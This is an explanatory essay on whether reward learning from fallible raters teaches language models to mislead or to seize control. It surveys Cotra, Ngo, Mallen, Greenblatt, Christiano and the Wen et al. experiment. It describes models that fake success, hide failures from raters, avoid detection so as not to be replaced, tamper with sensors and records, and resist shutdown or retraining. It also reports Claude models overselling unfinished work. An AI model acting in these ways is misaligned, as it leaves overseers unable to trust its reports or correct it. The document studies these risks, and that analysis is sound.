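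Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would end up with a complicated set of drives other than a desire for reward, as people did under evolution. She argues that whatever Alex wanted, it would probably get more of it if people could no longer retrain it or shut it down. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on Alex wanting reward, and Turner's argument that reward need not become a model's goal doesn't rebut it.

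Cotra accepts that Alex could come to truly want to help people, but even then it would have to play the training game to earn the highest reward. It would then behave the same in the laboratory as a model with quite different goals, and she sees no particular reason for training to favour the helpful model.

This part of the argument works only for drives that concern the future. The small model that learned to write "Certainly" had a verbal tic, and retraining it would not frustrate any goal. Cotra's conclusion follows only if Alex wants things that it could lose by remaining under human control. She assumes that Alex can make creative plans for long-term goals, since Magma trains it to do so, but a model can have that ability without having long-term goals of its own.

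If Cotra is right, better generalisation makes the problem worse. Larger models usually apply what they have learned to new situations more reliably, which helps when, for example, they have learned to avoid racist language. Cotra regards a takeover as another case of successful generalisation, in which a model that learned to maximise reward keeps doing so after its circumstances change.

### Predicting raters and learning to convince them

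Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an earlier, shorter version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AI to destroy humanity. He writes in item 20 that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best explanation of their ratings must also predict those errors. If raters rarely open the log, "raters approve of work that looks finished" predicts their choices better than "raters approve of finished work". Yudkowsky argues that a system that learned to predict ratings perfectly and then maximised them would kill the raters because, as he writes in another item, one way to get a high rating is to deceive, corrupt or replace the people who give it.

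The point about prediction is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish what goals the policy has. Yudkowsky himself denies, in item 16, that training a system on a target makes it pursue that target. Both he and Turner cite evolution, Turner to doubt that trained models will have reward as a goal, and Yudkowsky to doubt that developers can choose a model's goals at all. Item 20 is best read as a warning that teaching a very powerful system to maximise human approval would be fatal even if the training succeeded.

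In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe in more detail how a model might go from exploiting raters to having a general goal of convincing people. They start with what they call situationally-aware reward hacking. Like the last model in the table, a model that does this behaves as intended most of the time and exploits flaws in its feedback only where it predicts that nobody will notice. It might agree with a rater's stated opinions whether or not they are true, or tell only lies that researchers could not detect with their tools for inspecting its internals.

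Some of the required knowledge appeared early. Ngo and colleagues report that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a difficult set of questions about its own design and training. They worry that a model will use such knowledge unprompted to decide how to behave. That is harder than answering questions about itself, so the result is weaker evidence for their concern than it sounds.

They also cite a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues as a precursor. Simulated organisms evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stopped an unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards. The organisms had no understanding of what a researcher was, so the experiment shows that selection can produce well-timed misbehaviour without such understanding. Such misbehaviour is therefore poor evidence that a system understands its judges.

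To explain how exploiting raters could become a goal, Ngo and colleagues propose as a rule of thumb that, other things being equal, a model is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. If raters often give rewards because of false beliefs, being convincing correlates with reward more consistently than telling the truth does.

The goal might then broaden. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. This suggests that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". By the same reasoning, "convince people" may be simpler than "convince raters that failed tasks with long logs succeeded", so a flaw in how raters judge one kind of task could produce a general tendency to convince people.

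Proponents of this view accept that a model may learn honest goals alongside misleading ones, and that the honest goals might prevent serious harm. But they worry that a capable model searching for ways to achieve its goals will find the cases where its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. Nobody can yet predict which goals will determine the model's behavior solely from the rule of thumb that rewarding undetected deception teaches manipulation. In ordinary work, being right and being convincing nearly always earn the same reward, and the rule doesn't specify how often the rewards must differ before a model learns to prefer being convincing.

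### Variants that are harder to notice

Cotra mostly describes a model whose goal is reward. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen argues that training could just as plausibly produce a model whose goal is reinforcement, selection or some other measure of success in training. He calls all such models fitness-seekers. Their goals are simple, apply to every training task and can be pursued for their own sake. A scheming model, by contrast, has to keep in mind that behaving well serves some later aim, and this extra reasoning may fade because it brings no reward during training.

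The variants differ in how far ahead they look. Here an episode means a stretch of work whose actions share a reward.

| What the model pursues | How far it looks ahead | How risky Mallen thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| The return on its current action | The rewards that follow that action | Possibly less than a reward-seeker, because one action is too little for a takeover |
| Reward on the current episode | The end of the episode | Depends on how long the model thinks the episode is, but people would probably notice it at first |
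| Influence in deployment | Selection and the period of use that follows | More, because the model hides anything that might lead developers to replace it |

The return on an action at time t is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually counting for less:

G(t) = r(t) + γr(t + 1) + γ²r(t + 2) + …

When developers give a single reward at the end of an episode, as they usually do with language models, the first two variants behave alike. They could differ when a takeover would require many coordinated actions, because a return-seeker chooses each action only for that action's own return. Redwood Research doesn't think this offers much protection, since a return-seeker might still find ways to coordinate its actions.

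Developers might detect a reward-seeker with what Mallen calls an honest test. They would offer the model full control of its own training inside a sealed system and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believed the offer should accept, even if developers would then refuse to deploy it, while a model that wanted influence in deployment would decline.

Reward-seekers and influence-seekers would also look different to raters. On a poorly checked failure in the 100-task example, a reward-seeker lies because a 50% chance of 1 point is better than a certain 0.3 for admitting the failure. If developers discard any model they catch lying, an influence-seeker would admit the failure and accept the lower reward, so the more dangerous model would have the better record for honesty. A low rate of lying is therefore reassuring only if the model isn't avoiding lies to keep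 from being discarded.

Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise and expects real models to have mixed motives. The Redwood Research analysis also leaves out rote habits, such as writing the expected answer to a faulty test into a program. Mallen suspects that these habits are less dangerous, as do people who treat current models' faults as reflexes. Mallen and these people disagree about whether more training will leave the habits as they are or combine them into something more like a goal.

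### From looking successful to taking control

Ryan Greenblatt thinks current models are somewhere in between. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, hard, unsupervised tasks. The models skipped difficult parts and reported that they had finished. One ran a script to set up some computers, saw it fail and said the job was done. When he asked a model directly whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not.

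Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to look successful, possibly at the expense of succeeding. He doesn't believe it reflects a coherent misaligned goal or deliberate sabotage. He suspects it comes from a mix of habits that did well in training and something like motivated reasoning, and he blames poor grading of work that is hard to check. But he expects the problem to become catastrophic eventually if nobody solves it.

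An appendix to the Redwood Research essay, mostly by Mallen, describes one way this could happen. Suppose a coding model first learns to make its work look finished to a grader who checks it within minutes. Customers complain about the hidden faults, so the company starts training on real projects and bases the reward on how things look a month later. The model then learns to make its work look good for a month, which may include tampering with records that a later reviewer would read. As the tasks grow longer and the model becomes more capable, the most reliable way to look successful is eventually to control the people and computers that decide what counts as success.

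Extending the reward to cover later outcomes has a benefit as well as a drawback. A false "all tests passed" may fool a rater for ten minutes, but it is much less likely to go unnoticed through a month of customer use. If later checks caught ordinary overselling often enough that it lowered expected reward, training would discourage it, but would still reward any deception that went undetected for the month. On this account, deceptions would become fewer but last longer, so a fall in the number of false claims would not be evidence against it.

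The last step of the route is the weakest. In a later Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen gives three reasons why fitness-seekers may be safer than schemers. People can often give them what they want using few resources. Their actions do not all serve one goal, so a model rewarded for catching misbehaviour would probably report a copy of itself. Many of them would also misbehave openly before they became dangerous. Mallen partly shares the doubt that wanting reward on one episode would lead a model to take over the world.

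Mallen still expects trouble from very capable fitness-seekers. Even a model with modest goals might find taking what it wants by force more reliable than depending on unpredictable people. Its goals might also change. A model that has always sought reward may settle on a longer-term goal if it finds no reward to seek or receives an unusually ambitious assignment. It could pass that goal to other copies through shared notes or memory. One such change might be enough, because a model with long-term goals has a reason to spread them, while a model that wants only its current reward does not. A rival could also promise reward to models that helped it take power.

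If a model acquires its ambition during use, raters' mistakes are only an indirect cause of the takeover, because they would have produced only a model without a firm commitment to its developers' aims. Correcting the ratings might make this less likely, but developers would also need to watch how a model's aims changed after training. For the near term, however, Redwood Research sees the main risk in important safety work that looks good but isn't.

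### Whether training favours honesty anyway

Some researchers expect models to become honest even when lying earns somewhat more reward. In the Cold Takes appendices, Cotra replies to several reasons for expecting this.

Honesty may be easier for a model than deception, because an honest model can report what it believes, while a deceptive one also has to keep track of what it is trying to make others believe. Cotra accepts that this could lead training to produce an honest model if honesty earned almost as much reward as playing the training game, but she thinks raters' blind spots are too large for that. She also notes that people find lying hard, yet undercover agents do it when their lives depend on it.

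The advantage of selective lying over honesty depends heavily on the tasks. In the table above, it is less than 3%. If the model solved only 10 of the 100 tasks, and raters still checked a quarter of the failures poorly, honesty would average 0.37 and selective lying 0.415, about 12% more. A natural preference for honesty is therefore more likely to survive in easy, well-checked work than in the hard, long-running work where Greenblatt found most of the problems.

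Another hope is that a model will learn moral lessons early, while it is still too weak to deceive anyone. Most children learn not to steal while adults can still easily catch them, and as adults they don't constantly look for chances to steal. Cotra's appendices give two reasons to doubt the comparison. Early training could equally leave a model with some other attachment, such as curiosity, and steady rewards for deception could wear down an aversion to it. A language model also knows about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may try to maximise reward almost immediately.

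Optimists also point out that neural networks have often generalised better than theorists expected. Cotra replies that the networks have been surprisingly good at earning high reward, and that this is not reassuring when earning high reward differs from doing good work.

She has said she would have more confidence in researchers' claim that training will favour honesty over reward if they made many successful predictions of a similar kind in different areas. For example, they might first show that a model can recognise the colour red. They would then choose training that rewards it for approaching red objects, but predict that it will approach purple ones instead because that is a more natural result of training.

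It is reasonable to ask this of optimists, but Cotra's side needs to make successful predictions too. Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly" and "python" graders had the same kind of fault. Knowing what each one rewarded would not have been enough to predict that only the "python" grader would teach a model to invent results.

### From incentive to motive

Cotra says that training gives Alex an incentive to play the training game, meaning that doing so would earn more reward than the alternatives. She treats whether training would find that behaviour as a separate question, and believes that it would. She argues that honesty could earn as much reward only if training contained no situation in which the model could realise that deception would earn more.

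This is correct about the highest possible reward, but training does not always reach it. Egashira and colleagues' small models did not exploit the "python" trick when it worked only half the time, though a model that understood its grader as well as Alex does might have.

A model that did lie selectively might still be relying on cues such as the length of a log. Researchers could test this by changing what the raters are unable to check and telling the model about the change, without further training. Moving its false claims to the tasks the raters could no longer check would suggest that the model was using what it knew about them, whereas continuing to lie about long logs would suggest that it had learned a rule. In 2022 Cotra expected little from experiments, because models then lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. In the Cold Takes appendices she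 compares such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether humans will conquer the aliens' planet. Models now have much more of both abilities, so experiments bear more directly on her argument.

Even a model that passed this test might not want to escape human control. Students who know their professor's prejudices write essays to suit them, but they rarely go on to try to take power. Cotra considers a similar objection, that models willing to hurt people for their own ends should be as rare as psychopaths are among humans. She replies that a group that did not share their values would have almost total control over the copies of Alex, and that people in that position could rebel without being psychopaths.

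That reply assumes that Alex would mind being controlled. People mind because they have lasting interests that other people can damage. Training on misjudged work can explain why a model would learn to deceive its raters, but not why it would have lasting interests of its own. Cotra's argument for expecting a takeover depends on those interests coming from elsewhere, whether from training on long-term projects or from changes after deployment, and her evidence for this step is mostly analogy with people and evolution.

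## The view that harm comes gradually from optimising what can be measured

Cotra's argument assumes a model with lasting interests that people could frustrate. Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require such a model. AI systems throughout the economy get better at whatever people can measure, while people slowly lose the ability to notice that this isn't what they wanted. No system has to plan a takeover, and many of the early errors would look cosmetic to anyone inspecting them one at a time.

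### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's first example is an election. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. But trial and error wouldn't be enough to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because that requires understanding why one choice leads to a better society than another.

Many goals come in pairs, with one easier to measure than the other. Police can reduce reported crime or prevent crime, and a company can raise people's reported life satisfaction or help them live well. Institutions already favour the more measurable goal. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can search through far more strategies than people can, but only when it gets feedback on which ones worked. A rater's approval provides such feedback quickly and at little cost.

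In Part I, people give such systems more and more of society to run. Companies at first profit by serving customers, but eventually they profit mostly by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces make people feel safer, but eventually they do it by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who try to do good with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who persuade them that they have succeeded.

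People notice some of this and correct it by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses, much as a developer who discovers that a model lies about tasks with long logs can pay raters to read the logs. This works as long as people can find the next fault. As the system grows more complicated, finding faults becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand that job to AI systems as well. Those systems also learn by trial and error and need a measurable target, such as a fall in complaints.

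Christiano thinks this process could end with millions of systems collectively opposing any large attempt at reform. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people will vaguely sense that something is wrong, but countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. People really will get richer for a while, and well-informed people will disagree about whether the situation is bad.

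### Systems that want influence

Part II of Christiano's story is closer to the dangers that Cotra and Mallen describe. Training might produce models that score well and seem nice to gain influence, much like Mallen's influence-seekers. Later, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, so many automated systems might fail together that people could not recover. Influence-seekers would then have little reason to keep cooperating.

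The systems in Parts I and II of Christiano's "What failure looks like" differ in why they pursue the measured goal. A police system in Part I hides crimes because that improves the statistics, while a system in Part II improves the statistics to keep its position and would stop once it no longer needed to. Christiano says there is no clear line between a system pursuing a proxy that has broken down completely and one that is not pursuing the proxy at all.

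Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, complained in the discussion below the essay that readers had missed the robot armies. Christiano agreed that they were an important part of Part II. For Part I, he thought developers could probably build systems that actually avoid killing people, for example by rewarding actions that lead to videos raters find acceptable. Once things had gone wrong, the videos would still look fine, because recognising the problem would require understanding facts too complicated for any person to follow.

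### When the monitoring fails too

A video can also look fine because someone has tampered with the camera. Shulman quoted an earlier essay in which Christiano warned of this. An AI system that people reward for what sensors show can improve the world or control what reaches the sensors, and controlling the sensors is often easier because reality limits it less.

Christiano replied that he expected this kind of failure to come late. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps, where a weaker AI system could detect hints of corruption and give a low reward. He thought this defence would eventually fail.

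His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how this could happen. "Outer" alignment means rewarding the right thing, as opposed to making sure that a model's goals match what developers reward. In the story, automation speeds up economic growth, and AI systems occasionally do things that look good at first and turn out badly. One knowingly invests in a Ponzi scheme without the people relying on it realising. Everyone understands this kind of failure and many people work on it, but nobody finds a general solution. The best they can do is add sensors and audits, and wait longer before judging whether an action was good.

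Each improvement in monitoring catches some existing tricks but leaves those that can evade it. AI systems also do a growing share of the work, including the monitoring. Eventually they can fool all the sensors at once, and people can no longer distinguish a good world from one that only looks good. Christiano chose a world in which alignment was harder than he expected and society handled AI more competently than he expected, so the scenario was not his forecast. In his 2019 exchange with Shulman, he said his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe.

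### Small errors in work that checks other work

Cosmetic misalignment is harmless beyond the task only if nobody relies on the result for anything important. That is probably true of a flattering poem, but many tasks are meant to find faults in other work. A security audit that reads well but skips the hard part is as cosmetic as any other overselling, yet it leaves in place the faults it should have found.

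Suppose that a company's engineers, its auditors and a regulator each miss one fault in five, and that a fault reaches the public only if all three miss it. If they miss faults independently, 0.8% of faults get through (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on models that learned from raters with the same blind spots, they may miss the same faults, and up to 20% get through. The public could then be exposed to 25 times as many faults, even though none of the three has become less accurate.

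The harm from errors in checking is also harder to notice. Bad code written by a model may crash the program, but if another model reviewed that code badly, its record as a reviewer looks fine until the crash, and somebody still has to trace the crash back to the review.

Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) gives a human example: CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that affects officers' promotion and pay. It made cities safer at first, but officers began to leave crimes out of the records or misreport them. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. The measure was still of some use, since crime had fallen a lot, but the city relied on a figure that exaggerated its success, and the officers who produced that figure had a reason to keep it inflated.

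### Ways a measure can come apart from its goal

Christiano's story is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing high scores also chooses lucky noise.
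- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases, but optimisation leads to unusual cases where it doesn't.
- Causal: acting on the measure, or on something linked to it, breaks the connection that made it informative.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure.

Any inexact measure produces regressional error, but the error is mild. If quality and rating errors both follow bell curves with equal spread, a report that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be only 2 points better than average. Choosing high-scoring reports is therefore still worthwhile.

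The extremal and causal mechanisms can do more damage. In the extremal case, raters may judge ordinary reports well, but training can produce reports unlike any they have seen. In the causal case, developers might notice that careful reports include a list of tests, and reward the list. Lists then become common whether or not anyone ran the tests, so they no longer help raters identify careful work.

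Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known adversarial example is the cobra effect. According to a possibly invented story, British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A model that works out what its raters will miss resembles the breeders, while one that picks up a confident tone because raters happened to like it fits the extremal case better. Part I of Christiano's story can happen with either kind of model, which is one reason that knowing what models intend would not settle whether he is right.

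### When maximising a proxy reduces true value

Goodhart's law doesn't specify when chasing a measure leaves people worse off than before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this with a simple model of the world:

- A state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that people value, each with a minimum.
- True utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises.
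- Resources are limited. A state is possible only if its cost C(s) is at most 0, and raising any attribute raises the cost.
- The AI system maximises a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, which would raise the system's score.

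In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, x and y. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. In the dispute about raters, x could be a program's features, which raters can see, and y its security, which they can't. The program starts at x = 3 and y = 3. The optimiser first uses up the spare resources to add features, then gives up security one unit at a time to add more.

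| Stage | Features (proxy) | Security (ignored) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of security given up | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All security given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, but true utility rises and then falls. Giving up the first unit of security adds 0.42 units of features, while giving up the last adds only 0.08. An optimiser that ignores security gives up both. The best possible program has x and y both at about 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64.

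Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a simulated content recommender. Its designers cared equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy included only two of the four. True utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two the proxy included.

Their main theorem assumes compactness, meaning that for any level of true utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded region. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy pushes true utility below any given level, provided at least one ignored attribute can fall low enough. In the example, if security could fall to −10, features would rise only to 4.32 and true utility would end at about −5.7.

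Neth finds this condition too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm when attributes can't fall very far. If the program started at x = 2 and y = 2, even ruthless optimisation would raise its true utility from 4 to 4.25. Neth also finds the condition too strong because it isn't met whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies clearly can do harm in such a world.

He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some ignored attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now, because it drives the attribute to its minimum. The program that starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the one that starts at 2 and 2 doesn't. The danger is therefore greatest when things are already going fairly well because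 of attributes nobody measures.

This condition is more convincing, but it still concerns only where optimisation ends, not how long the fall takes. Developers don't usually maximise ratings without limit, and the RLHF penalty for drifting from the original model may stop training near the top of the table. The theoretical model also treats a proxy as one part of what people value, whereas a rating is at best a sign of good work. Neth notes that the first theorem still holds if the proxy is only a sign, because it only requires the proxy to rise with the things it measures.

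### Repairing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies can work. In the first, the AI system leaves unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits, which in the example means stopping at the second row, with a true utility of 6.58. In the second, people keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes where an extra unit of resources would currently add the most true utility. Combining the two eventually reaches the best possible state, given some further mathematical assumptions.

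Changing the proxy is the patching that Christiano describes. According to the proof, it requires a system that does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people respond, and does not interfere with their ability to change its goal. In Part I of Christiano's story, the last two requirements eventually stop being met.

Neth adds that people would have to measure every attribute at some point and know how much each one matters. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest rule, under which people optimise until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This doesn't promise the best result, and it still requires people to know whether things are getting worse. Raters who mistake polish for quality wouldn't know, because they would see improvement in every row of the table.

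In the model's example, maximising the proxy gives up 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39 units compared with the best program, so measuring security and maximising both attributes is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than that. Developers of ordinary software often have the resources to do this. On the gradual view, we should expect trouble where no available amount of checking would reveal what is missing.

### Safety research that only looks good

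Research on making AI safe may be one of those places. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that people worry too much about early powerful systems scheming against them. He thinks a likelier disaster begins with a company asking such a system how to align a far more capable successor. The system returns "slop", meaning work that seems plausible but is wrong. Nobody notices the mistake, and the company builds the successor. Catching every early system that schemes would not prevent this.

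Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry, based on his own experience of models overselling their work. In the Redwood Research essay, he argues that overselling harms safety research more than research on making models more capable. Companies can measure whether a model scores higher on a coding test, and customers complain about broken software, but there is no comparable test for whether an argument about a future system's motives is sound. Commercial pressure should therefore first fix the faults that are easy to notice.

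He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the faults he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will be virtually gone, on tasks as hard for the models then as his current tasks are for today's models. But he thinks similar faults will very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.

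Greenblatt also expects people to quickly hand nearly all safety work to AI systems once those systems are capable enough. That would be risky if the systems performed worst on open-ended, confusing questions. Having another model review the work helps, but the reviewing model sometimes accepts misleading write-ups, and a run that involves cheating may look better while accomplishing less.

The natural reply is Christiano's argument for early study, that researchers can test most proposed remedies on weaker models. A worthless remedy would often fail such a test. But testing protects only against slop whose claims can be checked on weaker models. A plausible argument that a remedy will keep working in a much more capable system could be wrong without failing any test available at the time.

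In Wentworth's scenario, the sloppy research causes the catastrophe indirectly, by leading a company to trust a successor that is itself dangerously misaligned. His argument therefore explains how cosmetic faults could lead to severe harm, but it works only if there is some reason to expect the successor to be dangerous.

### Whether people would notice

At the end of 2019, the pseudonymous writer grue_slinky doubted that Part I was likely enough to worry about and gave three objections in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*.

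One objection from history is that people usually apply a new tool too widely, notice where it fails and stop. Computers, for example, did not make people forget about love or justice. George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, used it to plan his diet and promised to eat whatever the computer produced. The first diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly.

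Commenters replied that Dantzig could ignore the computer's advice, whereas Christiano imagines systems that act for themselves and make subtler mistakes. One thought the story applied only once AI was responsible for perhaps 90% of the economy, a situation with little historical precedent. These replies are fair, but if the second is right, the story will be hard to test before it is too late.

The vinegar was also an error that anyone could spot. A rater who can't tell a good proof from a bad one wouldn't notice the error as Dantzig did, so the analogy is most reassuring about obvious mistakes, which are the least worrying kind.

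Another objection was that the problem should already have been visible, since companies were using a lot of machine learning. Some replies pointed to social media and to biased classifiers, which they attributed to nobody knowing how to measure fairness fully. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms maximising clicks make users' views more extreme because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Clarke also gives the example of police software that is biased against people of colour. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that it is unclear whether people would, on reflection, prefer to have more crime, higher costs and only human bias without the software.

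The argument from absence of evidence is less persuasive in 2026, because researchers who give models hard tasks report that the models oversell their results. This supports the early part of Christiano's story, in which systems do better on the measure than on the goal. Developers and users still notice many of these faults and complain about them, so the overselling isn't evidence that correction has failed.

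The remaining objection is that dependence on what is easy to measure is only one of deep learning's limitations. Deep learning also needs large amounts of data and struggles with cause and effect, and one could write an equally alarming story about either. A commenter replied that progress would probably overcome those other limitations, while the difficulty of learning what people mean instead of what they measure seemed most likely to remain. This is a judgement about future research, with little argument to support it. Still, collecting more data would fix a data shortage without correcting a blind spot that raters share.

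Shulman objected that the intermediate stage of Part I was unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse the damage, and if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that the gradual period might be short, perhaps lasting around a year before machines took over. He wrote about it because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

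### Whether the damage could become permanent

A bad proxy does lasting harm only if people can't replace it. Clarke noticed that Christiano had said little about why they couldn't, and suggested five reasons:

- Each company or government would lose out by giving up its AI systems alone.
- People who profit from the systems would lobby against restrictions.
- The available statistics would look good, so critics would have little to point to.
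- Society would come to depend on the systems, and people would lose the skills to replace them.
- The systems would resist changes that lowered their scores, by misleading people or by more direct means.

Clarke looked for historical cases of gradual harm. One is climate change, where competition, lobbying and uncertainty delayed action. Another is farming, which may have made most people's lives worse for thousands of years, but communities that took it up outnumbered their neighbours and could not easily go back to hunting and gathering.

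His closest parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed. Trade also made Māori richer at first. By 1872 the British had substantial control over the country's future. They broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war when Māori interests got in their way.

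Shah thought the comparison was good, and that dependence and active resistance were the main reasons to expect permanent damage. The comparison shows that a group can lose control through a series of individually sensible trades. But the British had their own aims before they arrived, so the final stage looks more like Part II than Part I. Clarke himself regards the precedents as far from decisive.

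How much a system could resist depends on how general it is. Clarke imagines a police system whose only aim is to minimise complaints before the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would have no reason to spend years persuading the public that complaining is useless. A system with broader aims might divide its critics or cut funding for research on its replacement. Shah adds that AI systems will probably communicate in ordinary language and work in separate units, as people in institutions do, which would make them easier to inspect.

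It is also unclear how bad the result would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the proxies often enough to capture most of what they value. He compares CompStat, which may have left cities less safe than they would have been without it, with the pressure on academics to publish, which distorts research but may still do more good than harm.

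An oversold AI economy would resemble one or another of these cases depending on whether anyone outside the system can still check its results. New York's police officers had seen the crimes themselves, so they could tell interviewers that crime had fallen half as much as the records showed.

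## Whether training on fallible feedback teaches models to mislead

People on all sides of the dispute expect training on mistaken approval to make a model better at winning approval. Lang and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, such training creates an incentive to mislead. But a real model might never find the misleading behaviour, or might get more approval by improving at the task. Researchers have studied whether real models learn to mislead separately for paid raters and for end users.

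### Judging against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the most direct test with human judges. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to check the models' work before and after training.

One task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether it was correct.

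The rewards used in training imitated human judgment. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a more general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings to do the same for programming, so they first watched how people check programs. Their subjects wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

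The judges were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 engineering and computing students. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The student programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The judges did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
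|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The rate at which judges accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading and 18.3 on programming, which Wen and colleagues report as 24.1% and 18.3%. The relative increase was about 60% for both tasks.

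In the earlier 100-task example, raters caught a fixed share of false claims, but here training lowered that share. Judges caught about 70% of wrong programs before training, the break-even point in that example, and 52% afterwards. If developers had then collected fresh ratings from these judges, false claims would have gone from breaking even to being well rewarded.

The judges tried as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes on the trained model's work. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the model improved at the task and its wrong outputs fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement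 learning itself, caused the problem.

On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training, but did so more convincingly after. One argument included invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure, so judges found them hard to read and relied on running tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the judge wrote. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

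Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the judges' tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests, and the judges also wrote easy tests, so a model could fool them without representing a judge.

They also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing. They take this to mean that unintended deception may look different inside a model. Alternatively, the model may not have known its programs were wrong, in which case there was no hidden knowledge to detect.

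### A reading test without the reading

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to build on this work. When they ran the original code on the reading task with the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model supplied with the code chose B for 88.5% of questions.

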